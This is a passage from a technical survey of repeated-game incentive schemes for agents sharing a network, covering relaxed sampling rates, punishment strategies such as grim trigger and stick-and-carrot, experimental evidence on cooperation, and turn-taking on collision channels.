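An outsider can only estimate an agent's discount factor δ, and the agent may not know it precisely either. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) study which equilibria hold without precise knowledge of δ. They define a *Blackwell equilibrium* as a single set of strategies that is optimal for every δ above some level.

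If agents observe one another's actions perfectly, the designer gives up little by requiring a Blackwell equilibrium. Cavounidis and colleagues prove a folk theorem for Blackwell equilibria, and Friedman's equilibria satisfy the definition. In the running example, sampling at 1 until somebody cheats and at 1.618 afterwards is an equilibrium at both δ = 0.45 and δ = 0.95, so the designer needs only a lower bound on δ.

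A punishment can fail if it requires the punisher to randomise. An agent will randomise between two rates only if both give it the same total cost. If one rate costs more in the present round, later rounds must make up the difference exactly, and an amount that is exact at δ = 0.90 is wrong at δ = 0.91. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that no scheme of later rewards avoids this problem. In one of their examples, a finely tuned random punishment holds a player's payoff down to 0.5, while the harshest punishment that works for a whole range of δ leaves the player 0.75 and a return to the one-round equilibrium leaves it 1.

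The results are much weaker when players observe each other less accurately. Cavounidis and colleagues consider the case where each player sees only its own noisy signal of what the other did, and the players' signals are independent given their actions. They show that in a class of games including the prisoner's dilemma, the only Blackwell equilibrium is then to repeat the one-round equilibrium forever. Hao and Duan's scheme has agents infer their rivals' rates from their own data, so it depends on those inferences being almost exact.

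### Agreed rates for impatient agents

If δ is below the threshold, the agents won't keep to the joint optimum. Hao and Duan then ask them for less. They raise the agreed rates until no agent would gain by cheating, and no further. For equal agents, the relaxed rate λ satisfies

λ = A − √(A² − B²)

Here B is an agent's best reply when all the others sample at λ, and A is the average of the selfish rate and B, weighted by δ and 1 − δ respectively. The formula comes from setting the agreed cost equal to its upper limit in the threshold condition, which gives a quadratic equation for the agent's own rate. Hao and Duan take the smaller root because it gives a lower total cost.

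Because B depends on λ, the designer has to solve the formula iteratively, starting with a guess for λ and feeding each result back in. The formula has more than one solution, although Hao and Duan describe it as unique. The selfish rate also always satisfies the formula, because A and B are equal there and the square root vanishes. A calculation that starts at the selfish rate never leaves it, but starting from the joint optimum avoids this.

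For two agents with c = 1 and μ = 1, the results are:

| δ | Agreed rate | Cost per agent | Share of the avoidable loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 4.236 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 1.52 | 4.177 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 4.128 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 1.27 | 4.056 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 1.13 | 4.016 | 93% |
| 0.42 or more | 1 | 4.000 | 100% |

Even very impatient agents can avoid most of the loss. At δ = 0.2, two agents avoid about three quarters of it, and ten agents avoid 74 per cent. With ten agents, the agreed rate is 3.56 instead of the selfish 9.11, and each agent's cost is 13.84 instead of 19.22.

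Agents need little patience to sustain a small cut in their rates. At the selfish equilibrium each agent is already at its best rate, so moving slightly away from it barely hurts the agent, while its rival's restraint brings a larger saving. If both agents lower their rates by 0.1 from there, each saves 0.059 per round and could gain only 0.003 by cheating. As the agreed rates fall, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the saving, so deeper restraint takes more patience. A prisoner's dilemma with two options doesn't allow partial restraint, so players just below the patience threshold cannot cooperate at all.

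The relaxed rate depends on δ, so errors in estimating δ matter, and overestimating it does much more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a designer believes that δ is 0.2 and asks for a rate of 1.27. If δ is really 0.3, the agents comply and each has a loss of 4.06 when 4.02 was possible. If δ is really 0.1, they cheat in the first round and each has a loss of 4.24 in every later round. A designer who is unsure of δ should therefore assume that the agents are less patient.

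### Whether people cooperate above the threshold

There seem to be no experiments on sampling rates, but there are many on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the usual design, two people play by computer for money, choose to cooperate or defect in each round, and know the probability that another round will follow. When the game ends, each starts a new one, usually with a different partner. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in the first round of a game.

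| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **δ below the threshold** | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| **δ at or above the threshold** | 51 | 49 | 53 |

Experience widens the gap, mostly because people below the threshold learn to defect. Dal Bó and Fréchette found the same pattern in an earlier experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, and concluded that cooperation lasts among experienced people only if it is a possible equilibrium.

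Even above the threshold, only about half of the participants cooperated on average, and cooperation ranged from almost none to very high depending on the combination of payoffs and δ.

Cooperation can depend on whether players know which round is the last, not just on how long they expect the game to be. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared groups playing games with a random end to groups playing games with a known last round and the same expected length. Cooperation was higher when the end was random. But Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey includes a public-goods experiment that found no such difference in contributions.

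The effect of δ depends on experience, which is awkward for a designer. From the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increases cooperation by about 13 percentage points in people's first game and by 61 points in their fifteenth. Two traffic services play one long game, so their opening round may look more like the first game than the fifteenth. However, professionals may work out the incentives better than students do.

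### Why passing the threshold is often not enough

The threshold calculation assumes that each agent is certain the other will cooperate. A real agent can't be certain, and restraint towards a selfish rival raises its cost in that round from 4.24 to 4.62. The threshold formula omits this loss, but Dal Bó and Fréchette find that people cooperate less when the corresponding loss is larger.

One way to allow for this doubt is to suppose that a player considers its partner equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect in every round. If grim trigger is the better choice even then, cooperation is *risk dominant*. This happens when

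δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ)

where g is the gain from cheating a cooperator and ℓ is the loss from cooperating with a cheat, both as multiples of what mutual cooperation saves per round. In the pooled data, 63 per cent of people cooperated by the fifteenth game when cooperation was risk dominant, and 20 per cent when it wasn't. Even risk dominance doesn't ensure that most people cooperate. Rates were high only when the payoffs and δ left a lot of room for doubt about the partner.

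The running example fits this test if each agent chooses only between the rates 1 and 1.618. Then g is 0.62 and ℓ is 1.62. The patience threshold is 0.38, a little lower than before because 1.618 isn't the best rate for cheating. But cooperation becomes risk dominant only at δ = 0.69. At δ = 0.5, an agent should cooperate only if it is at least 81 per cent sure that its rival will, compared with 16 per cent at δ = 0.9.

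Doubt about the partner isn't the only obstacle to cooperation. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), people played against a computer that they knew would use grim trigger, which removed that doubt. The best policy was to cooperate in every round if δ was above the threshold of 0.5 and defect in every round if it was below. Among students in the main laboratory sample, first-round cooperation rose from 10 per cent at δ = 0.1 to 76 per cent at δ = 0.7. The pooled data imply a much weaker response when people play each other, so uncertainty about partners does seem to reduce cooperation.

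But across all games and samples, only 1 to 3 per cent of people followed the right policy throughout. Between 40 and 54 per cent cooperated at least once after setting off the permanent punishment, when cooperating could only lose them money. Others began by cooperating and then defected in a round they guessed would be the last, although the game was equally likely to end in every round. Duffy and colleagues call this *end-timing*, and it became more common with experience.

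Software may set the sampling rates instead of people. Kasberger and colleagues compared human players with Q-learning, a simple method in which a program learns to estimate the long-run value of each action from the payoffs it has received. They tested twelve combinations of four values of δ, from 0.5 to 0.95, and three levels of reward for mutual cooperation. With the standard settings, people cooperated more than the programs in all twelve, and significantly more in eight. When the programs tried out more actions during training, they cooperated more than people where both δ and the reward were very high. Pairs of programs that trained only with each other hardly ever learned grim trigger, but it became common when programs changed partners within larger groups. A designer who relies on grim trigger would therefore have to build it into the software or check that the software has learned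 it.

Hao and Duan's planner could reduce the doubt by publicly recommending the same agreed rates to everyone, so that each agent knows what the others have been asked to do. Relaxing the agreed rate also helps, even when the agents are patient enough to sustain the joint optimum. At δ = 0.5, if the designer asks for a rate of 1.27 instead of 1, an agent choosing between that rate and 1.618 needs to be only 41 per cent sure that its rival will keep to the agreement, down from 81 per cent. The relaxed rate still removes about 76 per cent of the avoidable loss.

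## Choosing the punishment

A good punishment deters even fairly impatient agents, does little damage if a false alarm triggers it, and is one the agents would carry out. No option is best on all three criteria. The table compares seven punishments for the running example, in which two agents with c = 1 share a network with μ = 1 and have agreed to sample at rate 1. The last two columns show how much each agent loses while the punishment lasts, which is also the loss from a false alarm.

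| What follows a breach | Patience threshold | Extra cost to the cheat | Extra cost to the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both return to the selfish rate for one round | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| The same for two rounds | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| The same for three rounds | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| The same for ever (grim trigger) | 0.42 | 0.24 in every round | 0.24 in every round |
| Both flood the network at a rate of 2.54 for one round | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
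| The cheat samples at 1.20 and the other at 1.72 for one round | 0.37 | 0.47 | none |
| The provider discards half of the cheat's updates for one round | 0.17 | 1.00 | none |

(These figures, and the others below where no paper is named, are arithmetic from the cost formula. Recompute them before use.)

### Returning to the selfish equilibrium for a few rounds

Under the grim trigger, one misread measurement ends cooperation for good. The simplest fix is to end the punishment after a fixed number T of rounds. Hoang, Lu and colleagues (2015) call this the forgiving strategy in their survey, *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks*.

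A cheat in the running example gains 0.172 once and then loses 0.236 in each of the T rounds. It therefore keeps to the agreement if

0.172 ≤ 0.236 × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

With one round of punishment (T = 1), this requires δ to be at least 0.73. A second round lowers the threshold to 0.49, but adding every round after the third lowers it only from 0.44 to 0.42, because an agent with δ near 0.42 gives the fourth round of punishment only 3 per cent of the weight of the present round.

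A short punishment is enough to deter a very patient agent. At δ = 0.9, an agent that cheats gains 0.172 and loses 2.12 under the grim trigger. A single round of punishment reduces the loss to 0.212, which still exceeds the gain, and makes a false alarm a tenth as harmful. But a single round leaves little margin if the designer has misjudged δ or the gain from cheating. Two rounds raise the loss to 0.404, more than twice the gain, and seem a sensible default for agents this patient.

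This punishment is as credible as the grim trigger because it uses the same selfish rates. The agents don't need another rule to deal with those who fail to carry it out.

### Flooding the network once, then forgiving

Agents with δ below 0.42 can't sustain the joint optimum through any return to the selfish equilibrium, however long. They need a punishment that is worse than the selfish equilibrium, and they need a reason to carry it out. The economist Dilip Abreu found a simple way to provide both in a 1986 paper about firms that collude by restricting their output. The method is known as *stick and carrot*. For two sampling agents, it works like this:

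1. Both agents sample at the agreed rate of 1.
2. If either of them breaks the agreement, both sample at 2.54 in the next round. This is the stick.
3. If both do so, they return to a rate of 1 in the round after that. This is the carrot.
4. If either samples at any other rate during the flooding round, they repeat the flooding in the next round.

When both agents sample at 2.54, each has a cost of 4.934, well above the 4.236 of the selfish equilibrium. Two conditions must hold. The first is that an agent must not gain by over-sampling while the agreement is in force:

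4 − 3.828 ≤ δ × (4.934 − 4)

The left side is the gain from cheating, and the right side is the discounted loss from having a flooding round next instead of an ordinary one, so δ must be at least 0.18.

The second condition is that an agent must not gain by shirking the flood. If its rival samples at 2.54, its own best rate is 1.88, which would lower its cost in that round from 4.934 to 4.763. It would then face another flooding round instead of the return to the agreement:

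4.934 − 4.763 ≤ δ × (4.934 − 4)

This also requires a δ of about 0.18. The two requirements match because 2.54 is the best flooding rate. A lower rate makes the punishment too mild to deter over-sampling, and a higher one hurts the punishers too much for them to carry it out.

| Flooding rate | Cost of the flooding round | δ needed to prevent over-sampling | δ needed to prevent shirking |
|---|---|---|---|
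| 1.62 | 4.24 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 2.54 | 4.93 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 5.33 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

Even agents with δ below 0.18 do better with this method than with the grim trigger. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005), a blog post, quotes passages from Abreu's paper which state that solving one pair of equations gives both the best punishment of this kind and the most restraint it can sustain. For sampling agents, those equations are the two conditions above, each holding with equality. At δ = 0.1, they give an agreed rate of about 1.25 and a flooding rate of about 2.08. The agents then avoid about 80 per cent of the loss from selfish sampling, compared with 46 per cent under the grim trigger.

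Flooding has drawbacks, though. Hao and Duan point out that agents in their scheme are only ever tempted to over-sample, so each agent only has to watch for a rise in the others' total rate. In a flooding round, agents are tempted to sample too little, so they also have to watch for a drop, which can be hard to detect. With ten agents, the best flooding rate is about 27 each, and if one agent shirks, the total that any other agent observes drops by only about 5 per cent. If the agents wrongly conclude that somebody shirked, they all flood again. Many agents may also be unable to collect 27 updates in the time the network takes to deliver one.

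Abreu (1988) later generalised the idea in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* with a *simple penal code*, which consists of an agreed course of play and one prepared punishment for each player. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) restate its rules in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*. When a single player deviates from the agreement or from a punishment in progress, everyone switches to that player's punishment. If several players deviate at once, the current course of play continues. The code is a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when no player, at any point, can gain more from one deviation than it would then lose by being punished.

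The punishment depends on who deviated, not on how, so a small breach has the same consequence as a large one. This makes a designer's work much easier, and Fudenberg and Maskin note that Abreu showed such strategies can still sustain any outcome that a subgame-perfect equilibrium can.

The result assumes that players move simultaneously within a round. Mailath, Nocke and White (2004), in *When the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, give two examples with sequential moves in which only a punishment tailored to the type of deviation works. The result may therefore not hold if one service can see its rival's rate and respond before the round ends.

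### How much harm the others can do

If agent B samples at rate λ_B, the lowest cost agent A can achieve is 1 + 2√(1 + λ_B), which grows without bound as λ_B rises. A's minmax cost is therefore infinite unless something caps B's rate.

But the harm to A grows only with the square root of B's rate, while B's own sampling cost grows in proportion to the rate. To force A's cost up to 20, B would have to sample at about 89, which would raise its own cost to about 90. Punishments near the minmax level are therefore rarely practical here. They are also seldom needed, since a flood at 2.54 deters any agent with a δ above 0.18.

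In other shared systems, no punishment is harsher than the selfish equilibrium. *Spectrum Sharing for Unlicensed Bands* (Etkin, Parekh and Tse, 2007) studies wireless systems, such as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth networks, that interfere with one another in the same radio band. Each system chooses how to distribute its limited transmission power over the frequencies. If all the others spread their power evenly, a system does best to do the same, so even spreading is always an equilibrium, though often a poor one.

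In one of their examples, two equal systems receive each other's signals at a quarter of the strength of their own. If their power is 100 times the noise, each achieves about 2.3 bits per second per hertz when both spread their power over the whole band, and about 3.8 when each keeps to its own half. (Both figures come from putting a power of 100 into their formulas.) To enforce the division, both systems switch to spreading their power over the whole band for ever if either one leaves its half.

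Etkin and colleagues prove that no threat is harsher than a return to the selfish equilibrium. A system that spreads its power evenly is guaranteed at least its equilibrium data rate, because evenly spread interference is the worst that rivals with limited power can produce. Stick-and-carrot punishment therefore has no advantage over returning to that equilibrium.

The limit matters when the systems are unequal. A system that does well when everybody spreads loses little if the threat is carried out. Etkin and colleagues find that in very lopsided cases with a strong signal, one system ends up with as little as half the data rate it would have under a fair division. With weak signals, the loss is at most about 5 per cent. Sampling agents would be in a similar position if their equipment could not send much faster than the selfish rate.

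### Why tit-for-tat works badly here

Tit-for-tat is the best-known strategy for repeated games. A player starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's previous move. The strategy works poorly for sampling agents, although it is forgiving and easy to explain.

Suppose B always samples at the rate A chose in the previous round. If A raises its rate from 1 to 1.1 for one round, it gains 0.082, then loses 0.100 a round later when B copies the increase. This deters A only if δ is above 0.82. For a rise to 1.01, δ would have to be above 0.98, and for any δ below 1, a small enough increase benefits A. This is because, at the joint optimum, a very small increase benefits A almost exactly as much as it harms B. When B returns the same harm one round later, A discounts it and comes out ahead. Proportionate responses like copying therefore encourage small breaches. The grim trigger avoids this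 problem because it punishes a small breach as severely as a large one.

Restricting the agents to two rates, 1 and 1.618, removes the small breaches but creates a credibility problem. Tit-for-tat then deters cheating if δ is at least 0.38. If A cheats once anyway, B is supposed to retaliate while A returns to a rate of 1, after which A retaliates in turn, and the two alternate forever. B could avoid this by ignoring the breach, and it prefers to do so whenever δ is above 0.24. So whenever δ is high enough for the threat of retaliation to deter cheating, B would rather not carry it out.

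Hoang and colleagues list several variants of tit-for-tat. Generous tit-for-tat sometimes leaves a defection unpunished, and tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections. Both can stop a cycle of retaliation that began by accident, but they also weaken the penalty for deliberate cheating.

### Would the agents rather forget the breach?

In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent wants to abandon the punishment on its own, but the agents might want to abandon it together. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that this makes many threats not credible. After a breach, two agents about to return to the selfish equilibrium could both avoid losing 0.24 per round by ignoring the breach. If they can talk to each other, one will probably suggest it. The threat won't deter an agent that expects to be forgiven. This objection applies to every punishment that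 hurts both agents, including a flood.

Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it never leads the players into a situation that is worse for both than another it could lead to. The innocent player must therefore gain nothing by cutting the punishment short. In terms of costs, their test for patient players requires a pair of rates at which the cheat's cost is above its agreed cost, even with its best reply to the other agent's rate, while the other agent's cost is no higher than agreed.

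The running example passes this test. Suppose that for one round after a breach the cheat samples at 1.20 and the other agent at 1.72. The cheat's cost is then 4.47. It could lower that to 4.30 at best by choosing a different rate, but the punishment would then start again. The other agent's cost is just under 4.00, so it has no reason to skip the punishment.

This works for any δ above about 0.37. With two agents, then, the renegotiation-proof punishment requires less patience than the grim trigger but twice as much as flooding.

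Not every game allows this. Farrell and Maskin construct a version of stone-scissors-paper in which no threat survives renegotiation and players can only repeat the one-round equilibrium. When two firms compete on price, they can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least about 32 per cent of it. (One step in the proof of the general test was wrong, but Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, repaired it, and the test stands.)

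Several economists have replied that renegotiation is harder than the objection assumes. Rabin's *Reneging and Renegotiation* starts from the idea that players distrust promises from someone who has already cheated, so an offer to return to cooperation carries less weight. This allows much more cooperation than Farrell and Maskin's approach in some games and less in others.

Farrell and Maskin themselves describe two replies that rely on social norms. In de Marzo's, any player can insist at any time on going back to the original plan, so a renegotiated deal lasts only as long as everyone benefits from it. Asheim goes further by making renegotiation dangerous for the original cheat. If the two players call off the punishment, the innocent one can cheat in turn, which hurts the original cheat more than the punishment would have. The innocent player can then demand a return to the norm, which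 prescribes no penalty because both had abandoned the planned punishment.

An experiment also casts doubt on the objection. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) had pairs of people set prices in a two-period game. In the first period, each earned 60 if both chose the high price, but either could earn 114 by undercutting the other. In the second period, each earned 120 if both chose the high price and 30 if both chose the low one. A threat to choose the low price in the second period could therefore deter undercutting in the first, because a player who undercut would gain 54 but risk losing 90. If the players could talk between the periods, theory predicted that they would always agree on the high price for the second period, which would make the threat worthless and collusion impossible.

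There was more collusion when players could talk between periods than in any other version of the experiment. Players often talked their way out of punishments, so the monetary punishments were the weakest of all the versions with communication. But victims also used the chat to reproach cheaters "with high frequency and great enthusiasm". Reproach seems to have been an effective punishment that cost the victims little. It is much less clear whether it would work on a company, or on the software that sets a company's sampling rate.

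### Punishing everyone or only the cheat

Flooding and returning to the selfish equilibrium are both collective punishments, so nobody has to find out who cheated. Hao and Duan note this advantage for their own mechanism. In a network of ten, for example, an agent can work out the total rate of the other nine from its own average age, but it can't tell which of them raised it. With only two agents this doesn't matter, because an agent that didn't cheat knows the other one did.

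The disadvantage of flooding is that it harms agents who did not cheat. If one of ten agents cheats, the cost to each of the other nine rises from 12 to 19.22 per round. In a flooding round, that cost is about 37. An outsider who wanted to hurt the whole group would only have to make one agent appear to cheat.

Without outside help, the agents can't aim their updates at a cheat, because an update displaces whatever is in transit, no matter whose it is. They can only target the cheat by requiring it to sample slowly while they sample faster, as in the punishment with rates of 1.20 and 1.72. Targeting a cheat this way gets harder as the group grows.

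With c = 1, μ = 1 and N agents, each agent's agreed cost is N + 2. If the cheat samples at x and all the others at y, each innocent agent has a cost of N − 1 + y + (1 + x)/y. This is no more than N + 2 only if y + (1 + x)/y is at most 3, which limits y to 2.62 even if the cheat stops sampling. But unless y is above (N + 3)/4, the cheat can choose x to keep its own cost below N + 2. For two agents, this lower limit is 1.25, well below 2.62. It rises to 2.5 for seven agents and 2.75 for eight, so groups of eight or more can't punish a cheat without raising the innocent agents' costs above N + 2.

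Renegotiation is also harder to analyse in larger groups. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their own definitions are appropriate for more than two players, because some players could make a separate deal that excludes the rest.

### Letting the network punish

A machine can also do the punishing. *Repeated Games With Intervention* (Xiao, Park and van der Schaar, 2011) adds a device to the network that observes what everyone does and can lower users' payoffs after a breach. It can't reward anyone, and it does nothing while users comply. Its threats are credible because the designer programs it and it has no interests of its own. It loses nothing by punishing, and users can't negotiate their way out of a punishment after a breach.

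Xiao and colleagues show that such a device enlarges the set of outcomes that users can sustain and reduces the patience they need. The more power the device has to disrupt the network, the less patient users have to be, and the designer can calculate the minimum power required for a given group of users.

In the running example, suppose the device responds to a breach by sending ten dummy updates per unit of time for one round. If each agent then chooses the sampling rate that is best for itself, it samples at 3.85 and has a cost of 8.71. The patience threshold falls to about 0.04. Unlike flooding, this punishment needs no second condition, because neither agent has to act against its own interest. But the innocent agent suffers as much as the cheat, and a false alarm raises each agent's cost by 4.71.

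If the device can tell which agent each update belongs to, it can do better by discarding half of the cheat's updates as they enter the network. The cheat's best response is then to double its rate to 2. Half of those updates get through, so the other agent faces the same competition as under the agreement and still has a cost of 4, while the cheat has a cost of 5. This lowers the threshold to 0.17, slightly below that of flooding. The innocent agent could itself cheat during that round, but it would then be punished in the same way.

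However, a provider that can do this hardly needs a repeated game, because it could discard every update above the agreed rate as it arrives. Over-sampling would then only raise an agent's costs. A threat about the next round is useful only if the device identifies a breach too late to stop it. Xiao and colleagues also assume that the device and all the users observe everyone's actions perfectly. Discarding a paying customer's traffic would require a right that the provider's contracts may not give it.

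### What experiments show about sanctions

People who share a natural resource face a problem similar to that of agents on a network. If one fishing crew catches more, less remains for the others, and it is hard to keep anyone out. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) point out that fishers, irrigators and herders have often made rules, watched one another and punished offenders without an outside authority. They tested the common assumption that people in this position can't make credible commitments unless such an authority enforces them.

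*Covenants with and without a Sword: Self-Governance Is Possible* reports laboratory experiments that separated talk from punishment. Some groups could only talk, either once or repeatedly. Others could only sanction one another, repeatedly. A third set talked once and could then sanction one another repeatedly. The paper concludes that self-governance is possible. Its sanctions were separate from the use of the resource, whereas sampling agents without a device can punish only by sampling more. The results therefore support schemes with a separate sanction more directly than they support the grim trigger or flooding.

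Cooper and Kühn's experiment is closer to the sampling game, since its players could punish only through the prices they set. It also shows that credible threats reduce cheating more than promises do. Cooper and Kühn estimate that players who sent a credible threat, one severe enough to make cheating unprofitable, were 40 per cent less likely to cheat, and that receiving such a threat reduced cheating by 26 per cent. Sending a promise to be trustworthy reduced the sender's cheating by 19 per cent, but receiving one had no effect.

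The form of communication also mattered. When players could only choose from a short list of messages, collusion collapsed, even when the list let them specify a punishment. They used this option to threaten one another, but the punishments were too mild to make cheating unprofitable. With free chat before the game, collusion declined at first and then recovered. A planner who recommends sampling rates should therefore announce the punishment along with them, and show each agent in figures that cheating would leave it worse off.

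If software sets the rates, an announcement isn't enough, because the software has to behave accordingly. Sivachandran and Paleja offer a way to check this, although their aim is the opposite, to stop pricing programs from learning to collude at customers' expense. Their measure compares how a program behaves after its rival cooperates with how it behaves after the rival cheats. It is 0 if the program behaves identically in both cases and 1 if it never does the same thing in both.

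For two players, they prove that a punishment can sustain an agreement only if this measure exceeds a certain positive minimum. Penalising programs for high values during training substantially reduced collusion in their simulated markets. A designer who wants sampling agents to cooperate can use the same measure for the opposite purpose. A program that scores 0 has not learned to punish, so its rival can over-sample without consequence. A positive score is not enough to ensure cooperation, because the punishment may still be too mild.

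## Taking turns where transmissions collide

In the running example, a new update displaces the one in transit and may then get through itself, but on many radio channels nothing gets through when transmissions overlap. If the two traffic services had roadside sensors on the same frequency, an ice warning and a jam report sent at the same moment would both be lost. Lower sampling rates would prevent some of these collisions but also leave the channel silent part of the time, so the agents do better to agree on who sends when.

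The *collision model* divides time into slots. An update arrives only if exactly one agent transmits in the slot. Each agent collects its data at the moment it sends, so after a success its age equals the length of the slot. Otherwise, its age grows by that length.

### Why turns beat a steady rate

Suppose every slot has length 1. An agent with a steady rate transmits in each slot with a fixed probability. For two equal agents the best probability is one half. Each agent then succeeds in a quarter of the slots, both transmit and collide in another quarter, and neither transmits in the remaining quarter. The table compares the average age at the end of a slot under this arrangement with the average age under two ways of taking turns.

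| Number of agents | Best fixed probability | Turns drawn at random | Strict rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 25.8 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 270 | 100 | 50.5 |

(These figures, and the others in this section where no paper is named, are arithmetic from the model. Recompute them before use.)

Unequal probabilities don't solve the problem. If A transmits with probability p and B with probability q, A succeeds in a share p(1 − q) of the slots and B in a share q(1 − p). The square roots of these shares add up to at most 1. So if A succeeds in a quarter of the slots, B can succeed in at most a quarter. If they took turns, B could have the other three quarters. With fixed probabilities, the agents can fill every slot only if one of them always transmits and the other never does.

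Kaul and Yates (2017), in *Status Updates Over Unreliable Multiaccess Channels*, find that age is worse by a factor of about 2e, or 5.4, when agents send at random than when they take scheduled turns. The bottom row of the table is close to this. The factor e arises because, with many agents, only about 1/e of the slots carry a successful update. The 2 comes from irregular gaps between updates, which also occur when turns are drawn at random.

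The advantage is smaller if agents can detect that the channel is idle and move on quickly. If an idle slot lasts 0.01, two agents that each transmit with probability 0.1 fill about 91 per cent of the time with successful updates. But each would then have an incentive to transmit more often, as in the earlier sections.

Taking turns can also help when overlapping signals merely weaken each other. Xiao and van der Schaar (2012), in *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Among Repeatedly Interacting Selfish Users With Imperfect Monitoring*, compare constant and varying transmission power for two users who interfere strongly. Varying power can improve on even the best constant-power results for both users. *Energy-Efficient Nonstationary Spectrum Sharing* (2012) adds that when interference is strong, as it often is with many users, letting only one user transmit at a time is optimal.

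### A shared coin

Agents can take turns without a timetable if they all see the same random signal. For example, agents A and B might agree that A sends when a public coin shows heads and B sends when it shows tails. Such an arrangement is a *correlated equilibrium* if no agent gains by disobeying its instruction while the others obey theirs.

*Decentralized Knowledge and Learning in Strategic Multi-user Communication* (2008) illustrates the idea with two users who can each be aggressive or back off. If both are aggressive, they get nothing. If only one is, it gets 7 and the other gets 2, and if both back off, each gets 6. Suppose a fair coin decides who is aggressive. The user told to back off gets 2 instead of 0 by obeying, and the other gets 7 instead of 6, so neither has a reason to disobey. On average, each gets 4.5.

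A coin isn't always an improvement, though. In this game, each user could independently be aggressive with probability one third and get 4.67. A device that gives private instructions can raise this to 5 by telling both users to back off a third of the time. There is less reason to do that on a collision channel, because a slot delivers nothing when both agents back off.

### When turn-taking needs no threat

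In *Spectrum Sharing For Information Freshness*, Tyagi and colleagues (2023) study selfish sources on a collision channel. Under one of their rules, a shared signal picks a source at random to transmit in every slot. Under another, the source with the oldest data goes first. Neither rule includes a punishment. Both are subgame-perfect equilibria at any discount factor if a collision lasts at least as long as a successful transmission, but if collisions are shorter, neither is.

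With random turns, an agent told to wait can stay silent or jam the other agent's transmission. Its data age by the length of a success if it stays silent and by the length of a collision if it jams. Neither choice affects the next draw. So if collisions last at least as long as successes, the agent gains nothing by jamming, even if it cares only about the present slot. Under the oldest-first rule, jamming also delays the jammer's own turn, because the other agent's data are still the oldest and that agent transmits again.

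Tyagi and colleagues consider a third strategy, which uses the plan that is best for a single slot. Their introduction describes it as an equilibrium over a large range of discount factors when there are few sources, but in their results it is not an equilibrium for discount factors up to 0.99. These statements conflict, so a designer should check the strategy for the sources at hand before using it.

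How long collisions last depends on the equipment. In *Coexistence of Age and Throughput Optimizing Networks* (Gopal, Kaul and colleagues, 2019), collisions under WiFi's basic access method last at least as long as successful transmissions, because whole packets collide. WiFi devices can instead send a short request before each packet. Only the requests then collide, so a collision wastes much less time, but turn-taking is no longer automatically protected against cheats.

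### Short collisions

Suppose a success lasts 1 and a collision lasts 0.1. Two agents, A and B, follow the oldest-first rule. A has just sent, so A's age is 1 and it is B's turn. The table shows A's age at the end of each of the next four slots.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the schedule** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **A jams slot 1 and nobody punishes it** | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1 | 2 |
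| **A jams slot 1 and both transmit in every slot afterwards** | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Without punishment, A benefits from jamming at any discount factor δ. The gain, in discounted age over all slots, falls from 0.9 for an agent that ignores the future towards 0.3 as δ approaches 1. The cost of sampling need not discourage A either, because A can jam with any signal and doesn't have to collect data.

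Under a grim trigger, one jammed turn makes both agents transmit in every slot forever, so no update arrives again. The threat is credible because, if B is transmitting anyway, A's age grows by only 0.1 if A also transmits, but by 1 if A stays silent. *A Non-Cooperative Multiple Access Game for Timely Updates* (2020) finds that, with short collisions, transmitting is weakly dominant in a single round, meaning it is never worse than silence, whatever the others do.

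Permanent contention does little harm at first. A's age doesn't pass 1.5, its average on schedule, until the sixth slot. It then continues to grow without limit, so only a patient agent is deterred. Turn-taking holds if

δ ≥ (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.1) = 0.82

In general, the threshold is the difference between the lengths of a success and a collision, divided by their sum. It is 0.33 if a collision lasts half as long as a success, and 0.98 if it lasts a hundredth as long. When collisions are shorter, the punishment takes longer to hurt the agents, so they need more patience.

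A temporary punishment has to last longer than the two or three rounds that were enough on the displacement network. At least seven more collisions have to follow the jam, because with fewer, even a very patient agent would gain by jamming. With exactly seven, δ must be about 0.96 or higher, and the count has to restart if either agent stays silent during the punishment.

These results depend on averaging age over slots, so that a slot of length 0.1 counts as much as one of length 1. If age is averaged over real time, the oldest-first rule already deters A from jamming. Jamming B's turn only delays A's next delivery by 0.1, which raises A's average age over that cycle from 2 to 2.05. A still gains from jamming if turns rotate regardless of what happens or a coin flip decides each one, because it can then jam all of B's turns and deliver an update every 1.1 units of time on average instead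 of every 2. A simple rule that gives a turn back to whoever lost it to a collision can therefore keep an agent that cares about age in real time from jamming.

### Two networks with different aims

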